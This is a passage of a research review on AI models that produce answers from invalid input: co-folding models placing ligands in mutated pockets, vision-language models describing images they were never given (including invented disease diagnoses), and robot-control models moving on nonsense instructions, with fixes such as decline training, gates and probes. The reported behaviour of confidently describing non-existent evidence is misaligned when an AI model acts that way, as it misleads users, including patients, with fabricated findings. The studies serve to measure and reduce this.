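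The broadest test used AlphaFold 3 on the 285 complexes of CASF-2016, a standard collection. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position when the protein was unchanged. After the mutations, 42–52% still placed it there, depending on the type of mutation. The share of ligands that stayed in place was largely independent of the confidence score, so a stricter threshold would not have removed the problem. The researchers also found no protein family, ligand property or number of training examples that identified the vulnerable cases.

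### Is the old position wrong?

One could argue that the models answered reasonably and that only the researchers' expectation was wrong. The mutated proteins are valid sequences, and evolution often changes binding sites, which doesn't always stop a ligand from binding. Masters and colleagues did not make the mutants in a laboratory.

The objection has some merit for glycine. In the simulation, the probability that ATP is bound fell only from 0.61 to 0.42. Masters and colleagues explain that ATP keeps several contacts with the backbone and that nothing blocks its way into the site. A model that leaves ATP there is not clearly wrong, so the glycine results are weak evidence that co-folding models ignore physics. In simulations of the other two versions of CDK2, the ligand did not stay bound at all. The published simulations do not cover MEK1 or the 285 complexes, so it is unknown how many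 of the 42–52% are errors.

Several of the predicted structures had ligand atoms overlapping protein atoms, which is impossible even if a user reads the output as showing where the ligand would go if it did bind. Under that reading, the old pocket might still be the best guess available.

The expected answer can also be uncertain when a model does react to a change. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose bound to an enzyme, which should gradually weaken the binding. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the site after the first methyl group, and the paper describes this as the expected response. But in the paper's own simulation, that sugar was bound 81% of the time, and the figure fell to 6% only with the second methyl group, so Chai-1 probably reacted too early.

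Tests against measured structures avoid this uncertainty. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions by AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 with the measured effects of single mutations on a protein's shape. Both models had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that changed the structure most. This result concerns the protein, not the ligand, but it fits the same pattern of predictions changing too little when the sequence changes.

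Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network infers the structure largely from the protein's relatives, whose binding sites are intact. A protein with 11 altered residues still has the same closest relatives, so the database search very likely returns the same alignment and template structures. Most of the network's input is then unchanged, and only the sequence itself contains the mutations.

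The models may still have learned some physics. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative groups with more and more positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the altered part of the molecule partly out of the site. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, used a sampling method that brings out structures a model rarely produces. Boltz-2's structures included physically reasonable changes of shape, but the model favoured crystal-like states close to the training data. Hasyim concludes that it has both learned physics and memorised examples.

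### Training a model to leave loose ends

DeepMind's researchers had expected AlphaFold 3 to invent structure for disordered regions, a different kind of input. AlphaFold 2 calculates a single best estimate, while AlphaFold 3 samples one of many plausible structures. Abramson and colleagues found that a model that samples this way may invent a compact, plausible fold for a disordered region.

Abramson and colleagues countered this with cross-distillation, adding another model's predictions to the training data. The predictions came from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 that usually renders disordered regions as long, extended loops. AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate the loops, which they report greatly reduced invented structure. In effect, the older model's predictions supplied examples of regions left without structure, which the Protein Data Bank lacks. But these examples don't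 train the model to recognize ligands that do not bind.

AlphaFold 3 still invents some structure. EMBL-EBI's user guide, *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, calls this quite rare and says that the invented parts usually have a pLDDT confidence score well below 50. That score is the main warning, because an invented part may look like an ordinary helix instead of a ribbon. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025), however, compares AlphaFold 3's predictions with DisProt, a database of disordered regions, and counts 18% of the residues involved in biological processes as hallucinated. That figure includes order predicted as disorder as well as disorder predicted as order. Some disordered regions also take on a shape when they bind to a partner, so a mismatch with the database is not necessarily an invention.

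Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, distinguishes measures that prevent invented structure, such as cross-distillation, from those that flag it afterwards, such as pLDDT. He argues that scientists can draw reliable conclusions from a model that still hallucinates, as long as the surrounding procedure catches enough errors. He says the confidence component learns a different task, predicting error, so it can detect errors that the generating component keeps making. Pratt's results show where this can fail. AlphaFold 2's confidence component also learned from real proteins, and it gave high confidence scores to many random sequences.

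### Checking the structure against physics

AlphaFold 3 already includes some physical checks. It normally produces 25 candidate structures and ranks them, with a penalty for overlapping atoms and a bonus for disorder. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 protein–ligand complexes, Abramson and colleagues also divided a candidate's score by 100 if the ligand overlapped the protein or had the wrong handedness. Even so, 4.4% of the chosen structures had handedness errors. The ranking picks the best candidate even when all of them are bad, so the software still returns a structure.

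Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 can apply physics earlier, while the model is still removing noise. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes this method, called Boltz steering, which adds simple forces, for example to push overlapping atoms apart. The resulting structures should have fewer impossible features. But overlaps were among the clearest signs that a ligand did not fit its pocket, so removing them could hide the failure, just as forcing humidity to stay within limits could hide a failure in a weather forecast.

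Masters and colleagues recommend checking predictions in stages. A user can first count overlapping atoms and compare the charges on the ligand and the pocket, then rerun the model with different random seeds or slightly different inputs, and finally calculate energies or run a simulation. Counting overlapping atoms is not enough by itself. None of the predictions with positively charged versions of ATP had overlapping atoms, but the simulations never reproduced the original binding position for those molecules. Comparing the charges would have been more likely to catch them.

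### Newer co-folding models

Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz-1x, an updated Boltz-1, on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of drug targets. They compared its predictions with experimental structures. The top-ranked prediction put the ligand within 2.5 Å of its true position in 37% of cases. In 55 complexes, the ligand's centre was off by more than 5 Å. The model often placed allosteric ligands, which bind outside a protein's main pocket, in the main pocket. Boltz-2 did no better on complexes outside its own training data.

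In this study, a confidence score did help identify errors. Whenever Boltz wrongly put an allosteric ligand in the main pocket, its ipTM, a score for how well the molecules fit together, was below 0.80. By contrast, the receptor's pLDDT was hardly related to the accuracy of the receptor's structure.

Zhang and colleagues then used physics-based docking to repair 84 predictions that had roughly the right pocket but the wrong pose. For 45 of them, the top five poses included a correct one. A user would still have to recognise which one it was, and the more thorough docking method took an average of 400 CPU-hours and 60 GPU-hours. The study comes partly from Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.

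*Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* reports another case of a ligand placed in the wrong pocket. The drug zovegalisib binds to a mutated enzyme outside the ATP site. Every co-folding model tested put it in the ATP site, about 16 Å from its true position, even though most reproduced the enzyme's overall fold well.

Co-folding does much better when the familiar pocket is the right one. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025) tested co-folding models on unpublished structures of ligands bound to a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, Boltz-2 placed 52%, and a conventional docking program placed 41%. Accuracy did not depend noticeably on how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data. However, all 557 ligands bind in the protein's active site,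 and public databases already contained up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules for the same protein. AlphaFold 3 also missed the change in all 20 cases where a ligand forced a loop of the protein open.

Kim and colleagues also tried the models on molecules that do not bind, for which no position is correct. Docking scores separated binders from non-binders better than AlphaFold 3's confidence in the ligand did. Boltz-2's estimate of binding strength, which the older models don't provide, also did better than AlphaFold 3's confidence. Boltz-2 learned to make this estimate from about 1.2 million measurements. The estimate could let a user reject a ligand after the model has placed it, but it may not work for unfamiliar chemistry. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 picked out binders very well for one protein but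 worse than basic docking for another, and that it did better when the binders resembled molecules in its training data.

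## Image question answering: the image is missing or wrong

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so it could write that the image is missing, whereas a co-folding model can only return coordinates and has to put a ligand somewhere. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that leading vision-language models usually described an image even when they were given none.

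They call this the mirage effect, in which a model answers as if it had been given a photograph when it had not. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, such as adding a non-existent dog to the description of a real photograph.

### Two hundred questions without images

To measure the effect, Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that they never attached. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, which range from chest X-rays and tissue slides to licence plates, floor plans and paintings. GPT-5 then read each response and checked whether it mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The measure is

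mirage rate = 100% − (responses that mention the missing image or express uncertainty) / (all responses).

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average across the categories, they confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, both with textbook detail.

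The mirage rate depends on how strongly the prompt implies an image is present. Researchers who test these models often add an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With that instruction, most models had mirage rates of 90–100%. The companies' own chat apps mentioned the missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference. A failed upload may therefore be riskier than a forgotten one, since the software may still report an attachment.

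A judge that reads only the response could misclassify it. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to a different model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The verdicts matched the labels well when the image was blank and much less well when it was the wrong image, so the judge is probably adequate for Phantom-0.

### What the invented images contain

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as a photo of a skin mole or an electrocardiogram, without attaching one. They ran each request with 200 random seeds. "Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease, taken together, were more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

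The prompt stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", and both probably made the model more likely to name a disease. The test fairly imitates software in which an upload has failed unnoticed, but it does not show how often the model would invent a disease if the request were more neutral.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the skew comes from the training data, because images tend to enter a collection when they show something noteworthy. For example, people photograph the moles that worry them. This explanation fits the results, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test it.

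### Benchmark scores without the images

A mirage can still contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

Some of this is chance. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions about radiology images, so a model that scores 80% with the images would keep over 60% of that score by guessing at random. The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. By the paper's own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The model answered 32% correctly without the images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 percentage points.

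They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Chance can't explain this result, so the wording of the questions evidently reveals a lot about the answers.

Asadi and colleagues therefore propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so the filter must account for part of the fall, because it discards questions whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong one. If three models guessed independently at random, the filter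 would still remove 49% of five-option questions.

### Does the missing image affect the answer?

In another test on three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and did not change in two.

If GPT-5.1 had already been answering as though there were no image, this instruction should have barely changed its accuracy. The drop suggests that the image's absence normally has little influence on the answer. Asadi and colleagues think the model works in a different mode when it treats the image as present, and then picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when guessing. But they tested one model with one wording, and asking for a guess may itself change the answers. A prompt that mentioned the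 missing image without asking for a guess would help separate the two effects.

Newer models can often recognise a bad image if the prompt asks them to check. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a wrong one or a black one. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the invalid inputs without expressing uncertainty, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. (The paper's own figures are lower because they are shares of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid.) When the prompt also asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 15% of the invalid inputs, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%.

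The difference is probably smaller than these figures imply, because the judge for the plain questions looked only for uncertainty and so also counted correct descriptions of the wrong image as failures. Even so, these models seem able to check whether an input is valid, though they often don't by default. Smaller models were worse at this, and Gemma3-4B still accepted about 81% of the invalid inputs when asked to classify them.

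### What ignoring the image costs in training

Ahmed and colleagues trace the mirage effect to the training loss. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The lowest average loss any model can reach is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both the question and the image are known. A model that ignores the image can get no lower than *H*(*A* | *Q*), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference is

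*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose a training set contains only the question "Is there a fracture?", the answer is "no" for 95% of the X-rays, and the X-ray always settles the matter. A model that reads the X-rays perfectly has a loss of 0. A model that ignores them does best by giving "no" a probability of 95% every time, and its loss is

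−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20.

An untrained model that gives each answer a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. A model can therefore achieve 71% of the possible improvement by learning how often each answer occurs, without using the images. If half the X-rays showed fractures, a model that ignored the images would still have a loss of 0.69.

A model can still gain the remaining 0.20 by looking at the image, and the result does not determine which kind of model training will produce. How much the image helps depends on the questions. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. The image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only 1 point on MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions. Without the images, the models declined to answer 43% of the document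 questions and 3% of the medical ones.

We would expect this pattern if models learn to depend on images where images matter. However, the document questions are mostly open-ended and the medical ones are multiple-choice. Among questions of the same format, the relationship almost disappeared in both cases, so the format may explain much of the difference.

The small penalty for ignoring images can't fully explain mirages. The loss doesn't cover missing images, so even a model that reads every valid image perfectly could still produce mirages when the image is missing.

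### The imputation formula

Ahmed and colleagues fill this gap with their assumption that the model imputes the missing image. In symbols, it is

*p*(*a* | *q*, ∅) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v* ≈ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*\*).

The left side is the probability of answer *a* to question *q* with no image. The weight *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the probability of image *v* given that question, according to the training data, and *v*\* is the most likely image.

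The equality is an assumption. The approximation after it also requires that the likely images mostly lead to the same answer. In the fracture example, averaging over possible X-rays gives "no" 95% of the time, while using only the most likely X-ray, which shows no fracture, gives "no" every time. Gemini 3 Pro's varied diagnoses look more like samples from the average.

If the weights match the training data, the average equals *p*(*a* | *q*), the frequency of each answer given that question. A model could give the same answers by falling back on these frequencies, without representing any image. The formula can't show whether a model represents an X-ray or has only learned that the answer to most X-ray questions is "no".

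### Training on blank and wrong images

The remedy that Ahmed and colleagues propose, TIDE, has two stages. The contrast stage trains only the projector, the component that converts image features into vectors for the language model. For each question, the program takes the right image and four wrong ones and calculates how similar each image's vector is to the question's. If *s*₀ is the similarity for the right image and *s*₁ to *s*₄ are those for the wrong ones, training minimises

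−log [exp(*s*₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(*sₖ*/0.2)].

If the projector gave all five images the same vector, this loss would be log 5, or about 1.61. The loss falls as the right image becomes more similar to the question than the other four are.

The decline stage then trains small additions to the language model's weights. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong image from a different domain. The target is the correct answer when the question has its own image, and otherwise a statement that the image is blank or does not show what the question asks about.

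The paper's theory only partly supports the contrast stage. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores images cannot be optimal under a related contrast, which measures how much an image raises the probability of the right answer. The proof does not cover the similarity scores they used. In a preliminary study, they trained a model with the contrast the proof does cover, and the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

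They applied the two stages to ten models, some with several random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. Their mirage rate is the share of blank and wrong images that the model treated as valid evidence, according to a judge that received a description of the actual image. This rate fell in every configuration, from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% afterwards. A comparison with human labels suggests the judge overcounts mirages both before and after training.

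The main drawback of the training is that models reject more valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 2.6% of valid images before training and 3.5–25.0% afterward, depending on which of four seeds was used. The seeds with the fewest mirages had the most false rejections. A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9%, but it rejected 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

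Much of the variation between seeds seems to come from how readily the model declines to answer. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the first token of the refusal in one Qwen version. On their development questions, this cut false rejections from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from about 6% to 10.3%. Developers can therefore adjust the balance between false rejections and mirages after training, within limits.

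### Which examples matter

Ahmed and colleagues ran the decline stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training sets to find out which examples produce the effect. The middle columns of the table give the mirage rate for each kind of invalid image.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | Valid images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
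| Valid images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and wrong from same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and wrong from other domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training only on valid images nearly eliminated the model's ability to decline. The short target answers may be partly responsible, since instructing the original model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Adding blank images taught the model to decline only blank images. General refusal training, which used unanswerable questions about valid images, did not help either.

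Training with wrong images picked at random worked as well as training with carefully selected ones. The training also generalised to domains that Ahmed and colleagues left out of it, with an average mirage rate of 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full recipe trained on every domain.

Most of the improvement comes from the decline stage. By itself, it lowered the overall mirage rate on the development questions to 6.1%, about the same as both stages together, and it rejected fewer valid images. The contrast stage by itself raised Qwen's mirage rate on the test questions from 45.0% to 72.6%. The combination did slightly better on MMStar, the benchmark outside the training data, with a mirage rate of 5.2% compared with 7.3% for the decline stage alone.

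### When the wrong image is of the right kind

Across the four Qwen seeds, the full recipe lowered the mirage rate from 73.9% to 0.4% for blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% for images from another domain. The rate fell less for wrong images from the same domain, from 37.5% to 24.4%. The same order held in all 15 configurations.

A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, and it can reject a street scene paired with a question about a colon because the subjects differ. To reject the wrong chest X-ray, it has to compare the details of the question with those of the image. Some questions contain too little detail for that. If a user asks whether the lungs are clear and the software attaches another patient's X-ray, the question still fits the image, and the model would need the patient's records to detect the mistake.

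Ahmed and colleagues tried to exclude pairs in which the wrong image plausibly showed what the question asked about, and their audit found only two among 3,000 training pairs. Two annotators still disagreed about whether the model's response was a mirage in 46 of 140 cases with same-domain images, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images.

An image can also be the right one but lack the part that matters. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on pictures of objects with an essential part erased. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 98.3% of the parts in the original pictures but gave the right answer for 44.1% of the edited ones. GPT-5.2 scored 93.2% and 57.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.9% and 75.4%. As with a wrong image from the same domain, almost everything in the edited picture fits the question.

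### Checking the image before releasing an answer

Software can check the image before the model answers, without changing the model. It can detect a missing image by counting the attachments, which takes no machine learning. For blank and wrong images, Miah and colleagues developed TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment), which uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text.

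CLIP divides an image into patches and processes them in layers. At each layer, TC-LIA compares every patch with the question and averages the ten best matches. If the image is relevant, this average should rise in the later layers. The final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.50 × (similarity of the whole image to the question) + 0.25 × (late-layer average) + 0.15 × (rise from early to late layers) + 0.10 × (slope across layers).

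The gate rejects the input if the score is too low. The score uses hand-set weights, and calculating it adds about 6.5% to the vision-language model's running time.

TC-LIA sorted 83.5% of inputs correctly as related, unrelated or blank, and it let about 10% of the invalid ones through. It may also have rejected up to 36% of the valid inputs, which made up a quarter of the total. The rate would be that high if all the other errors were rejections of valid inputs. The true figure may be close to 36%, because the method confused few blank images with anything else.

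For the strongest models, asking the model to classify the image first looks like a better compromise. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 15% of invalid inputs and rejected at most 3% of valid ones. Combining its classification with TC-LIA and some simpler measurements reduced the share of invalid inputs accepted to 8%, but raised the share of valid inputs rejected to as much as 22%. The better choice depends on how much worse a mirage is than an unnecessary refusal.

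The layer-by-layer tracking adds little to a plain comparison of the whole image with the question. When Miah and colleagues made that comparison with SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, it did slightly better by itself. On same-domain wrong images from ReXVQA, TC-LIA's AUC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

Ahmed's group, which shares three authors with Miah's, compared gates with training. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a SigLIP gate had the same mirage rate as TIDE, 6.0%, and rejected slightly fewer valid images (25.8% against 29.2%). But training can also improve a model's answers, which a gate cannot do. The TIDE-trained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the original model behind the gate. On the other models, TIDE usually had the lower mirage rate when both methods rejected the same share of valid images.

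### Probes of hidden activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In tests by Miah and colleagues, a probe of Qwen2.5-VL-7B separated valid images from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.825 for TC-LIA. The activations therefore contain evidence of the mismatch that the model's answer often doesn't reflect. Each model needs its own probe, and probing requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't offer for models such as GPT-5.4. The choice of layer also matters, since a probe of an earlier layer scored only 0.813.

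In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a harder case, in which the model has the right image but answers without using it. A single answer can't reveal this, so they ran each question with and without the image. They labelled an answer a mirage if both runs gave the same result in similar words, and grounded if the model without the image said it needed one. They trained their probes on pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image, one with each label, to keep the probes from relying on the topic.

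Linear probes of the main activations predicted the label with 57–75% accuracy on two open models, where guessing gives 50%. Probes of the difference between the activations with and without the image were much more accurate, reaching up to 97.4% on VQA-RAD. This result is less impressive because the label also comes from comparing the two runs, and the activations included those for the responses.

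The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions reveal little about their answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize from this that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model builds a false image internally and answers from it, and in the other it answers from the text alone. These correspond to imputation and reversion, which Ahmed and colleagues' formula cannot separate. Cleaning up the wording of questions could reduce mirages based on text but might leave those based on false images. The evidence for the two kinds consists of differences between benchmarks. Testing the hypothesis would mean altering the suspected internal image and checking whether the answer changes.

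The method did less well than training as a practical detector. Ahmed and colleagues ran the published code on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scored the results with a judge that read only the responses. Invalid inputs still produced mirages 13.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% after the decline stage. Accuracy on valid images was also lower, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%.

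## Robot control: instructions that mean nothing

Many robot-control models are vision-language models that developers have modified to output movements instead of text. A robot running one can't reply that it doesn't see the requested object or doesn't understand the request. It can only move its arm or hold it still, and in tests so far it has almost always moved.

### From camera images to arm movements

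A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. Two widely tested examples, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA, each have two parts. A vision-language model encodes the images and the instruction as vectors, and a second network, the action expert, uses these vectors to produce a chunk, a short series of movement commands. In LIBERO, a popular simulator for testing such models, each command is seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it.

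The action expert starts with a chunk *A* of random numbers and adjusts it in several small steps:

*A* ← *A* + *δ* · *v*(*A*, images, instruction),

where *δ* is the step size and *v* is the network's estimate of the direction from random numbers to a suitable movement. During training, the correct *v* is the demonstrated chunk minus the random one, and the loss is the squared error. Any instruction, even an empty one, gives some value of *v* and therefore some chunk. The robot carries out all or part of it, takes new images and repeats the process. Some models, such as OpenVLA, write their commands as tokens instead, but those tokens also stand for movements.

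The closest a model can come to refusing is to output a chunk of zeros, which holds the arm still but doesn't indicate why. Training does little to teach a model to do this. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that each demonstration begins with a task and ends when the robot has completed it, and that some developers also delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move.

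### Nonsense instructions and missing bottles

LIBERO has four commonly used suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In one Object task, the arm is instructed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced that instruction with "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm made nearly the same movements as before. When the bottle was removed, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air. When a can of alphabet soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

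These are qualitative examples, and the paper doesn't name the model that produced them. It reports success rates only for other changes. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) succeeded 0% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. This is consistent with the arm going to a remembered place, but the test didn't involve meaningless instructions.

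In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction, and the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, stayed largely unchanged on the Object suite. When they blacked out all the camera images, success fell to nearly zero in every model they tried. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and changed the goal to match. Success again fell to nearly zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

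Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore language completely, but their figures don't support that for every model. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 97.1% to 81.5%, but it lowered π0's from 94.2% to 61.0% and OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 26.8%.

### Random sentences that do lower success

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced instructions with random sentences built from templates, along the lines of "The purple wrench is resting next to the cake." They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video. Success at the original task fell for all four models in every suite:

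| LIBERO suite | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% → 66.4% | 97.7% → 53.2% | 98.2% → 37.4% | 98.5% → 75.2% |
| Object | 98.2% → 64.9% | 98.5% → 52.8% | 100.0% → 87.0% | 99.6% → 49.2% |
| Goal | 98.0% → 11.7% | 97.5% → 4.0% | 97.0% → 4.8% | 97.2% → 12.0% |
| Long | 92.4% → 78.6% | 94.4% → 59.6% | 95.2% → 47.6% | 98.5% → 79.8% |

Much of the apparent conflict with the salad dressing example comes from the choice of suite. In the Object suite, the layout of the scene identifies the task, so a model can succeed without reading the instruction. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one kitchen, so a model can't tell from the image which one the user wants. A model that always carried out the same task would be right about 10% of the time, which is close to what the four models scored.

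The result also depends on how success is measured. An arm that heads for the bottle but fumbles the grasp has made nearly the same movement as one that succeeds, but the simulator records a failure. Results differ between models too. On Object, Fast-WAM kept most of its success, while LingBot-VA lost half. A sentence about a wrench may also disturb a model more than "xxx" does, because it contains nouns and sometimes a command. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

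One disagreement, over how OpenVLA-OFT performs with a blank instruction, is harder to explain. Fei and colleagues found a significant drop only on the Long suite, but Jang and colleagues cite another group's finding that the model completed at most 12.0% of Goal tasks. The second result is easier to believe because the Goal tasks share a kitchen.

### What the arm does when it fails

A robot that fails at the original task may have stopped, tried and missed, or done something else. Jang and colleagues separated these outcomes by checking after every step whether any of the ten Goal tasks was complete. They counted the robot as holding still only if it touched nothing, completed nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of where it started. They tested six models with three instructions (an empty one, "do something" and "xxx"), running every model on each instruction from the same 200 starting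 positions. The robot did not hold still in any of these 3,600 episodes.

With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed the episode's assigned task 9.0% of the time, which would be a 91% failure rate on a normal benchmark. But it completed one of the ten tasks in 94.0% of episodes, most often by putting the bowl on the plate. Four other models completed some task in 30.5–63.0% of episodes. The sixth model, SmolVLA, rarely completed any task, but the first object it touched was the stove in 198 of 200 episodes.

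Each model favoured one or two tasks, and its most frequent task was the same for all three inputs. This resembles reversion, although task frequencies in the training data don't explain the choice. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned one of the two GR00T models on 20 demonstrations of each task, yet it mostly put the wine bottle on the rack or turned on the stove.

Impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", didn't stop the robot either. The two GR00T models never held still, and they completed some unrequested task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the one model tested completed a task in 63.5% of episodes.

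In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight models on 1,413 contradictory, false or impossible instructions and on the valid originals. The models reached the original goal less often with the invalid instructions, by between 17.3 percentage points (π0.5) and 56.2 (OpenVLA). Hou, Wu and Chang then looked only at cases where a model had succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one. On average, the arm still got 58.6–74.1% as far towards the original target as it had in the valid run, and its movements were only 13.3–37.0% smaller. If the arm had refused to move, these figures would have been 0% and 100%. These are averages, and in some of the failures the arm did depart from its usual path.

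### Where the instruction goes

Jiang and colleagues also changed the requested object in the Object suite to another one in plain view. The arm went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials. On a real robot, π0.5 picked up the original object 74.2% of the time and the requested one 5.8%. Yet a linear probe could read the name of the requested object from the model's activations with almost perfect accuracy. The probe's task was easy because it read the activations at the instruction's own tokens, which include the name, but its success shows that fine-tuning had not erased the name there.

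The instruction seems to have limited influence later in the model. An estimate based on attention put its share of the input to π0.5's action expert at 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. Images or the robot's state contributed more. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's representations of instructions clustered by the object named in the instruction. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that either finding explains the wrong grasps.

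Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used activation patching to find the layers where language affects the robot's movement. They ran a model on a corrupted instruction, replaced one layer's activations with those from the correct instruction, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. In GR00T N1.7, the effect was concentrated in early, regularly spaced layers, which matches the model's design, where the action network receives the instruction only in every fourth layer. In π0.5, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

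Both models' predicted movements differed greatly from the demonstrated ones when the instruction was empty, but only slightly when it named an absent object. A movement that differed greatly could still be towards the stove, as Jang's results show.

The best causal evidence comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action expert by two routes. The image tokens can read the instruction, which helps the model find the named object in the picture, or the action expert can read the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one and blocked each route in turn:

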